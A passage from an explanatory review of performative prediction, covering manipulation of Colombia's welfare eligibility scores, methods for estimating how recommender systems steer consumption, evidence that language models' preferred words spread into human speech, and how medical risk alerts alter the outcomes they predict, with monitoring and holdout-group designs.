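The first four values are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the last six are. The drop appeared in the first full year after officials learned the formula and kept growing until 2001. A study that ended in 1998 would have measured only about half of the eventual response. The curve fits well, but it has two adjustable parameters and only six points to match, so the fit isn't strong evidence for geometric decay. Because municipalities interviewed most households only once, the growth reflects manipulation spreading to new interviews rather than the same families adapting further each year.

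Before officials knew the formula, they responded to the system by conducting more interviews, and the number rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1997. Many people believed at first that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. The extra interviews were legal and didn't distort anyone's score. Once people understood that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, changing the answers became more useful than adding interviews.

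The country changed over the same ten years, and a severe recession in 1999 made many families poorer. Camacho and Conover could separate the effects of these changes from manipulation because other government surveys had asked similar questions in 1993, 1997 and 2003, when the answers had no effect on anyone's benefits. They used those answers to calculate the scores the formula would have given, and found no drop at 47 in any of the three years. The survey scores moved up over the decade as the economy grew, while the official scores moved down. The formula couldn't have caused the drop either, since the scores from the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers are spread smoothly around 47.

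### Who changed the scores

Any of several people could have lowered a family's score. Families could hide their possessions, and there were stories of households borrowing each other's children for the interview. Interviewers could write down false answers, and clerks or politicians could alter answers later.

Camacho and Conover found the best evidence against local officials. They searched for families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in the places where this was most common. Of these, 97% had scores below the line, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all showed a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator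 and data-entry clerk, a pattern that families copying from their neighbours are very unlikely to have produced.

The link with elections supports the same conclusion. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been closer. In the same months a year earlier, this relation was weaker and could have been due to chance. However, the main comparison has only 132 observations, and the closeness of the previous election explains little of the variation between municipalities.

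Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had false scores. The suspiciously similar records cover only about a seventh of that number, so it is unclear who altered most of the rest. Families may have played a larger part than these records suggest. Camacho and Conover cite a study that documents manipulation by individuals in the next census, which began in 2003.

In this episode, strategic adaptation changed the families' recorded features but not their living conditions. In many cases, the people who adapted were officials who wanted the families' votes, not the families themselves. Loan officers at a bank could similarly learn which answers get an application approved, and the bank would miss this if it surveyed only applicants about how they respond to the model.

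The government used the same formula throughout the ten years, so the records allow a comparison of behavior before and after officials understood it, but not a comparison between two formulas. Björkegren and colleagues created the same before-and-after contrast by random assignment in Kenya, for a week at a time. Colombia had no random assignment, but its officials had six years to act on what they knew. In 2003 the Colombian government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. This might have allowed a comparison between two formulas if so much else hadn't changed at the same time.

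The pile-up also makes the cut-off unreliable for studying the effects of health insurance after 1997, since many people just below it were there only because someone had altered their answers.

### Estimating how far a platform steers its users

Recommendation systems often have no fixed cut-off and no date on which users learn the rule. They also react constantly to what people watch, which makes their effect hard to isolate. If someone who gets many recommendations for cryptocurrency videos watches a lot of them, the recommendations may have caused the viewing, or the person's earlier viewing may have caused both.

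Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, proposed a way to separate these explanations without randomising anything. In the first version of the paper they called the quantity they wanted the "steerability of consumption", meaning how much a change in the platform's action changes what people consume in the next period. They describe the platform and its users with two equations:

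x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

Here x is what a person consumes, and u is what the platform recommends. Consumption depends on the previous period's consumption through f and on the previous recommendations through g, which describes the steering. The random term ξ is an outside shock, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin. The platform reacts to consumption through h, and r carries over part of its earlier recommendations.

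An example with invented numbers shows how shocks can reveal g. Suppose that

x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + 0.3u(t−1) + ξ(t)

u(t) = 0.4x(t) + 0.5u(t−1)

where x is hours of cryptocurrency videos a week and u is the number of such videos that the platform recommends each day. Last week Ana watched 5 hours, but Ben watched 15 because of a news story. The platform reacted by recommending 4 videos a day to Ana and 8 to Ben. This week, other events happen to bring both of them to 10 hours. The platform hasn't fully forgotten last week, so it now recommends 6 videos to Ana and 8 to Ben.

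If there are no further shocks, Ana will watch 6.8 hours next week and Ben will watch 7.4. They watched the same amount this week, so only Ben's two extra recommendations can explain the difference of 0.6 hours. Each recommendation adds 0.3 hours, which is the true effect in the first equation.

The comparison needs shocks in two consecutive weeks. Last week's shock gave Ana and Ben different recommendations, and this week's made their viewing equal again. Cheng and colleagues proved that two such shocks are enough to identify the effect, whatever the shape of the four functions, as long as the platform responds to changes in consumption. If all the functions are linear, one shock can be enough when the researcher has a longer record. The platform must also carry over some of its earlier recommendations. Without the 0.5u(t−1) in the second equation, Ana and Ben would get identical recommendations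 this week, leaving nothing to compare.

The most doubtful assumption is that older habits affect next week's viewing only through this week's viewing and recommendations. Suppose each hour watched last week also directly adds 0.1 hours next week. Ben watched ten hours more than Ana last week, so he would be 1.6 hours ahead of her next week instead of 0.6. The method would attribute the whole gap to the recommendations and estimate an effect of 0.8 per video, more than twice the true value. The proofs also assume that shocks in different weeks are independent, but a craze for cryptocurrency may last for months.

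A researcher can account for habits that last several weeks by comparing only people with the same history over those weeks, but there may then be too few matches. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this in the 2023 version of the paper, using sales of avocados in American regions from 2015 to 2018. They treated the price as the platform's action and the quantity sold as consumption. When they accounted for one earlier period, they estimated that a high price reduced sales by about 15%. When they accounted for nine, half of the sales histories never occurred with a high price, so the method could not give an estimate.

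They also tested the method on a simulated recommender, where they could calculate the true answer. It recommended items on four topics to 2,000 simulated users, who rated an item one point higher if they had recently seen another on the same topic. For one user, the researchers estimated the average rating that recommendations on a given topic would produce. The estimates were within 0.1 points of the truth for a random recommender and for one that kept learning, but further off for one that had stopped learning. Users' memory lasted three periods, and when the researchers accounted for all three, the 751 periods of data did not cover every combination of topic and history.

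Neither test checks the method against a known effect on a real platform. The avocado data are real, but the true effect is unknown, and it is the effect of a price rather than a prediction. A good check would be to apply the method to a platform's ordinary records and compare the result with a randomised experiment on the same platform, such as the long advertising experiments.

The method also measures only how people respond to particular recommendations one period later. If people learned over months to distrust a recommender, f and g would change, but the model treats both as fixed. The method's result would therefore be a poor guide to what happens after a platform adopts a very different algorithm and people get used to it.

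### Language models and the words people use

A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people have written. If people then start using the words that the model uses unusually often, they change the text that later models learn to predict. Unlike the other forms of performativity in this section, this one affects almost everyone who uses the language, including people who never use a chatbot.

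Most of the estimates concern writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) brings together several of them:

| Material | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in 2024 | Authors used a language model on at least 13.5% |
| Computer science papers up to September 2024 | Language models modified up to 22% of the content |
| Mathematics papers and papers in the Nature portfolio, same period | Up to 9% |
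| Peer reviews at AI conferences | Language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text |

These numbers are evidence that people use language models to write, but not that the models have changed how people write on their own. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to edit a paragraph and keeps the word "delve" from its version may never use the word when writing unaided. This difference is important for studying whether people have adapted, though it may not matter for performativity in the sense of the loan example, because later models train on the published text regardless of who chose the words.

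Speech is better evidence of that. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, identified words that ChatGPT tends to use, then looked for them in recordings of people talking. According to Scientific American, they found the words by having ChatGPT edit millions of pages of emails, essays, and academic and news articles. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and in 360,000 academic talks.

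In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But conference speakers may read from scripts that a model helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reduces this problem by using only unscripted conversations from podcasts. It leaves out 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and compares word use before and after. The researchers chose popular podcasts about technology and science because the speakers had probably come across AI-written text. This choice makes an effect easier to find, but the result may not apply to other speakers.

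### No unexposed population

All of these studies compare language before and after a single event. Words also go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researcher has to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. The ideal comparison would be a similar group of English speakers who had no contact with the model or with anyone who used it, but there can be few such groups now, if any.

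Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, which replaces the missing comparison group with a weighted mixture of other series. The researcher chooses weights that make the mixture closely follow the series of interest before the event, and treats any later gap between them as the effect. When nearly all speakers are exposed, other words are the natural candidates for the mixture. Suppose "delve" and a mixture of comparable words both rose by 2% a year until 2022, and then "delve" rose by 50% while the mixture kept rising by 2%. General trends in how people speak can't explain the gap, because they would have affected the mixture too.

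A trend that affects only "delve" could still explain that word's rise, but this is less plausible when many of the words the model uses unusually often rise at the same time. The abrupt timing is therefore the strongest part of the evidence. However, the words aren't independent, because most of them belong to formal, academic English. If podcasts became more academic after 2022, perhaps because more researchers appeared on them to discuss AI, many of these words would become more common together.

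The model may also change how often people use the comparison words. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" becomes less common. This interference between words exaggerates the estimated effect if the mixture includes "explore". But interference between people makes a comparison of users with non-users underestimate the total effect, even with random assignment, because someone who has never used ChatGPT can learn "delve" from a colleague who has. A randomized experiment could separate the effect of exposure from fashion, but it couldn't reproduce years of contact with colleagues who use the same words.

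Comparing successive models would allow a stronger test. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews evidence that the overuse of these words comes from training on human feedback, not from a model's architecture or the text it first learned from. Companies change that training between models, so successive models may overuse different words. If each new set of words became more common in speech shortly after its model was released, and the earlier words became less common, ordinary drift would be a poor explanation. The estimates of writing in the table end in 2024, so they can't show how people have responded to the models of the past two years.

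### Different comparisons and different records

How many years of records a researcher needs depends on the comparison. A pile-up of scores can appear within a year, and the researcher can detect it without waiting for outcomes. An effect on graduation takes at least four years to appear in a single cohort, and measuring it requires many cohorts.

| Study | What the researchers compare | What this reveals about the distribution map | Length of record |
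|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues, Wisconsin | Students just above and just below a cut-off | The effect of a label on outcomes, near the cut-off only | Four cohorts were too few, and about 16 might be enough |
| Camacho and Conover, Colombia | Scores before and after officials learned the formula, and scores from surveys with nothing at stake | How recorded features change under one formula | Four years before and six after |
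| Cheng and colleagues | People with the same recent consumption but different recommendations | The response to a recommendation one period later | A few periods for many people, and far more data if habits last longer |
| Yakura and colleagues | A model's preferred words and other words, before and after its release | The change in language after one release, with direct and indirect exposure combined | Several years before the release, to establish the trend |

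A bank could use the first two comparisons together. It would first count applicants on each side of its cut-off for a low interest rate. If they pile up on the favourable side, applicants have adapted, and the bank shouldn't use the cut-off to estimate how the interest rate affects defaults. If they don't, the cut-off may be safe to use, but applicants could still have adapted without knowing exactly where it is. To check, the bank would need, as Colombia had, a measure of the same features from people who had no reason to change their answers.

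## Medical risk models whose warnings change the outcome

A hospital knows within a month whether a discharged patient has come back, whereas Wisconsin waited four years to see whether a student graduated. Many of the features in a medical model, such as age or a blood test from the day of admission, are recorded before the model gives a warning, so the warning can't change them. Hospitals also record treatments, which show at least part of what doctors did after the warning. These advantages have let medical statisticians develop unusually thorough methods for studying outcome performativity.

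### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a model estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 10% chance of dying, and 100 of them would die without extra treatment. The model's alerts prompt doctors to give the patients extra treatment, which saves 40 lives. The hospital records 60 deaths where the model predicted 100, so the model seems to overestimate the risk, although it correctly predicted what would have happened without the alerts. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will estimate a 6% risk for similar patients.

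Liley, Emerson and colleagues studied this practice, which they call naive updating, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). The new model estimates patients' risk when doctors can see the old score, but the hospital then removes that score. The table continues the example with two ways doctors might respond. In the middle column, they treat patients with higher scores more intensively, and each point of score lowers the death rate by 0.4 points. In the last column, they give the full treatment to everyone with a score above 8% and nothing extra to anyone else, which creates a cycle like the one described for Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

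| Version of the model | Treatment in proportion to the score | Treatment only above 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Score 10%, 60 deaths | Score 10%, 60 deaths |
| First update | Score 6%, 76 deaths | Score 6%, 100 deaths |
| Second update | Score 7.6%, 70 deaths | Score 10%, 60 deaths |
| Third update | Score 7.0%, 72 deaths | Score 6%, 100 deaths |
| Eventually | Score 7.1%, 71 deaths | Keeps alternating |

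Liley and colleagues proved that both patterns are general. If doctors do more for patients with higher scores, exactly one score would stay the same after retraining. Successive scores settle there if doctors respond gently enough. But if, near that score, an extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by a point or more, the scores eventually swing between two values. The proof assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and that neither the patients nor the doctors' habits change, so the swings can happen without model error or outside changes.

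The final model in the middle column is performatively stable, and its predictions are exactly right. But 71 patients die under it, compared with 60 under the original model, which seemed inaccurate. The lighter treatment frees some staff and money for other patients. However, Liley and colleagues give an example in which the scores stop changing and the hospital still doesn't make the best use of limited treatment.

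Naive updating can also mislead a hospital about particular risks. Suppose a score correctly links a drug to emergency admissions, and doctors take high-risk patients off it. If the hospital recorded the patients' medication before the doctors acted, its data will wrongly show that many people stayed well while taking the drug, and the next score will underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues also constructed a case in which the method for fitting the model improves but the model's measured accuracy falls, because doctors' responses to the previous score have altered the data, so a hospital could reject the better model.

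### A warning that brings about what it predicts

Doctors sometimes respond to a bad prognosis by treating less. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analysed how such a policy can hurt patients while the model still seems to work.

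Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to cut back because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

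The table adds invented numbers for 1,000 patients in each group. The last column gives the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
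| Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only | 600 | 250 | 0.68 |

Under the new policy, 150 fewer patients survive to six months, yet the model ranks patients better than before. The reverse would happen in the earlier alert example, where treatment brings high-risk patients' risk closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls because the model is useful. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore withdraw some that save lives.

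Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
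| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table is valid only if the mix of patients stays the same, and few hospitals have treated everyone or no one. But it shows that nobody can interpret a deployed model's AUC without knowing how doctors treated patients before deployment.

Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 25% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, doctors either made the same decisions as before or changed them only where treatment makes no difference, so the model was useless for treatment decisions. Perdomo's result that a forecaster can always achieve calibration doesn't contradict this, because it only requires predictions to match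 outcomes after deployment.

But a model can stay calibrated while patients get the wrong care. If doctors had never given radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 25% of those patients would have survived both before and after deployment. The model would be calibrated throughout, and doctors might take its low scores as a reason to keep withholding radiotherapy. They could not learn from the records alone that the treatment would have helped.

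### Monitoring patients on standard care

A hospital can check whether a model still predicts untreated risk accurately by looking at the patients who received only standard care, since extra treatment didn't alter their outcomes. But doctors mostly give extra treatment to patients with high scores, so the remaining patients are not typical. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares predictions and outcomes among patients with the same score. If the model is still accurate, about 20 of every 200 standard-care patients with a 10% predicted risk of death should die.

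The comparison is valid under an assumption called conditional exchangeability:

Y(0) ⊥ A | score

Y(0) is what would happen to the patient on standard care, A is the doctor's decision to treat, and ⊥ means the two are independent. So among patients with the same score, doctors must be no better than chance at picking out those who would die without treatment. The hospital can relax this assumption by comparing patients who also have the same age or test results, but only if the records include them.

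Experienced doctors often notice things that the records leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of dying without treatment, and doctors treat the 800 who look worse. If no one were treated, 90 of those 800 and 10 of the other 200 would die, so the model is right for the group as a whole. But only 5% of the untreated patients die, so the hospital concludes that the model's estimate is twice the true risk.

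Feng and colleagues proved that monitoring can still detect a change in the model's accuracy if this five-point gap stays the same over time. In that case, if the death rate among untreated patients with a 10% score rises from 5% to 8%, the risk that all patients with that score would face without treatment has also risen by three points. But the gap could easily change as doctors get used to a model. If they come to trust it and treat 950 of the 1,000, the 50 they leave untreated will probably be healthier still.

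The method also needs enough untreated patients at every score, but doctors who trust a good model leave few patients untreated. If they treat 98% of the 1,000 patients, only 20 remain untreated, and about two of those would be expected to die. The hospital could learn almost nothing if one or two more or fewer died.

Feng and colleagues' procedure adds up evidence from patient to patient and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They used it on real records from the COVID-19 pandemic to detect that a risk model's calibration had worsened. The model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022). The procedure tests a model's accuracy over time and doesn't show whether patients were better off.

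Randomising the treatment would remove the need to assume conditional exchangeability. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated such randomisation for a model that predicts readmission. The two options were to book a follow-up appointment within five days or to discharge the patient without one. In the randomised version, patients were still more likely to get the recommended option, but by a smaller margin than when doctors decided.

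Randomisation led to faster alarms when the risk changed for patients with a follow-up appointment, but slower ones when it changed for patients without one. This was because doctors gave fewer patients an appointment without randomisation, which produced more data about those who had none. A monitor that ignored the effect of the appointments gave the fastest alarm when everyone's risk rose, but was among the slowest in some other cases.

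### Withholding the score from some patients

Liley and colleagues suggested a simpler source of data on untreated risk, a holdout group. The hospital chooses some patients at random and doesn't calculate a score for them, so their doctors treat them as they would without the model. The hospital then trains the next model on these patients alone. In the first example, 10% of similar patients in the holdout group would die, and the new model would correctly give them a 10% risk.

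Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't replace the holdout group, because doctors chose which patients to leave untreated. The holdout group also serves as a trial of the model. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of holdout patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 25% of other patients with such tumours, and the hospital would discover the harm that the AUC did not show.

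The cost is that holdout patients go without a score that might help them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large the group should be. If N is the total number of patients and n of them are in the holdout group, the total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, for example the chance of illness, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate, so k₂(n) falls, but by less and less. The best size is where holding out one more patient does as much harm to that patient as the slightly better model prevents among all the others:

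k₁ − k₂(n) = (N − n) × (fall in k₂ from one more training case)

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Aspirin has risks too, so doctors give it only to women at high risk. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or 400,000 women per model. They estimated that the best holdout group would have 10,271 women, about 2.6%. With a group that size, they expected 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years.

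The paper's figures imply that about 17 to 32 women in the holdout group would develop pre-eclampsia because they had no score. The range is wide because the paper gives two values for the rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. A second method put the best holdout size at 13,313, with 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. A group that is slightly too large is safer than one that is too small, because a small group can produce a much worse model for everyone else. All these numbers depend on artificial data that imitate the original study, since the researchers had no access to the real records.

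Larger populations need a smaller share of people in the holdout group. If the model's squared error halves when the training data double, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population size. A health service with four times as many pregnancies would hold out about twice as many women, or 1.3% instead of 2.6%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that withholding the score from a holdout group seems "ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternatives can be worse. Without a holdout group, the service has to keep using an ageing model or retrain on distorted data, and either choice gives everybody inaccurate scores. Equipoise, or uncertainty about whether the score helps, can't justify the holdout group, because the calculation assumes that it does help. The case for a holdout group is therefore strongest where ordinary care is already good and the illness isn't serious.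 Where patients could die for lack of a score, a holdout group exposes some of them to that risk for the benefit of later patients.

Doctors can also undermine the comparison. After a year of using the score, they may have learned which patients it flags and treat similar patients in the holdout group the same way. A hospital can try to prevent this by assigning whole wards or doctors to work without the score, but those doctors may have used it before. Differences between wards also add uncertainty, as differences between towns do for the bank.

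### Evidence from sepsis alerts

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design, a cluster-randomised trial, as the best test of whether a model helps patients. Some of the strongest real evaluations concern alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly with antibiotics. But only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 systematic review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, measured what happened in practice after the alerts.

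One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. At three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model's warnings changed treatment. Faster antibiotics should save lives, but these figures don't measure survival.

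The evidence on deaths comes from studies without random assignment. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describes an evaluation of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an alert in use at several hospitals. Among patients with an alert, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for recorded differences. The study therefore compares fast responses to slow ones, not care with the model to care without it. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients get better care anyway. They may also respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, which would hide some of the benefit. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias.

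The same review reports a 17% relative fall in mortality after a hospital introduced a different sepsis model. The researchers estimated how many patients would have died without the model, adjusting for the season, the mix of patients and the existing trend in deaths. This comparison does include a period without the model, but another improvement in care at about the same time could explain part of the fall.

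These two results measure patients' survival, so they don't show whether either model stayed accurate. To tell a successful alert from a faulty model, a hospital would need to report both deaths and the model's accuracy, ideally with a holdout group.

### Changes beyond the outcome

Kehrenberg and colleagues regard outcome performativity as the only setting in which deployment lock-in and slow adaptation are "not that restrictive". The sepsis trial supports this view, since it compared patients with and without an alert and its main outcome was known within hours of each patient's arrival. But the trial compared one model with no model, and it provides little evidence about how a hospital changes after years with the model.

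Doctors also adapt to the warnings over time. The developers of TREWS found that clinicians' use of it depended on their earlier experience with it, and suggested that trust would keep changing. A doctor who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, while another may stop looking for signs of sepsis that the alerts usually catch. Although each patient's outcome is known within days, medical staff could take years to settle into a stable way of responding to the alerts.

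The patients and their recorded features can change too. Fybish and Susnjak note that a model used for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, may alter who comes to the hospital. They also suggest that patients might exaggerate their symptoms if they know that a high readmission score brings extra follow-up care. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues list possible sources of bias, including doctors who consult a model only for difficult cases and insurers whose payments depend on predicted risk. If insurers paid more for high-risk patients, a hospital would have a reason to record more diagnoses, and the next model would use those diagnoses as features. That would be strategic adaptation by an institution, as in Colombia, and an analysis of outcome performativity would not cover it.

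Some outcomes also depend on a doctor's judgement. Feng and colleagues give the example of an emergency doctor who is more likely to readmit a patient because the model predicted a high risk of readmission. The prediction then comes true although the patient's health hasn't changed, and better monitoring of readmissions wouldn't reveal the problem. The hospital could partly guard against this by also recording an outcome that nobody at the hospital decides, such as death within 30 days.
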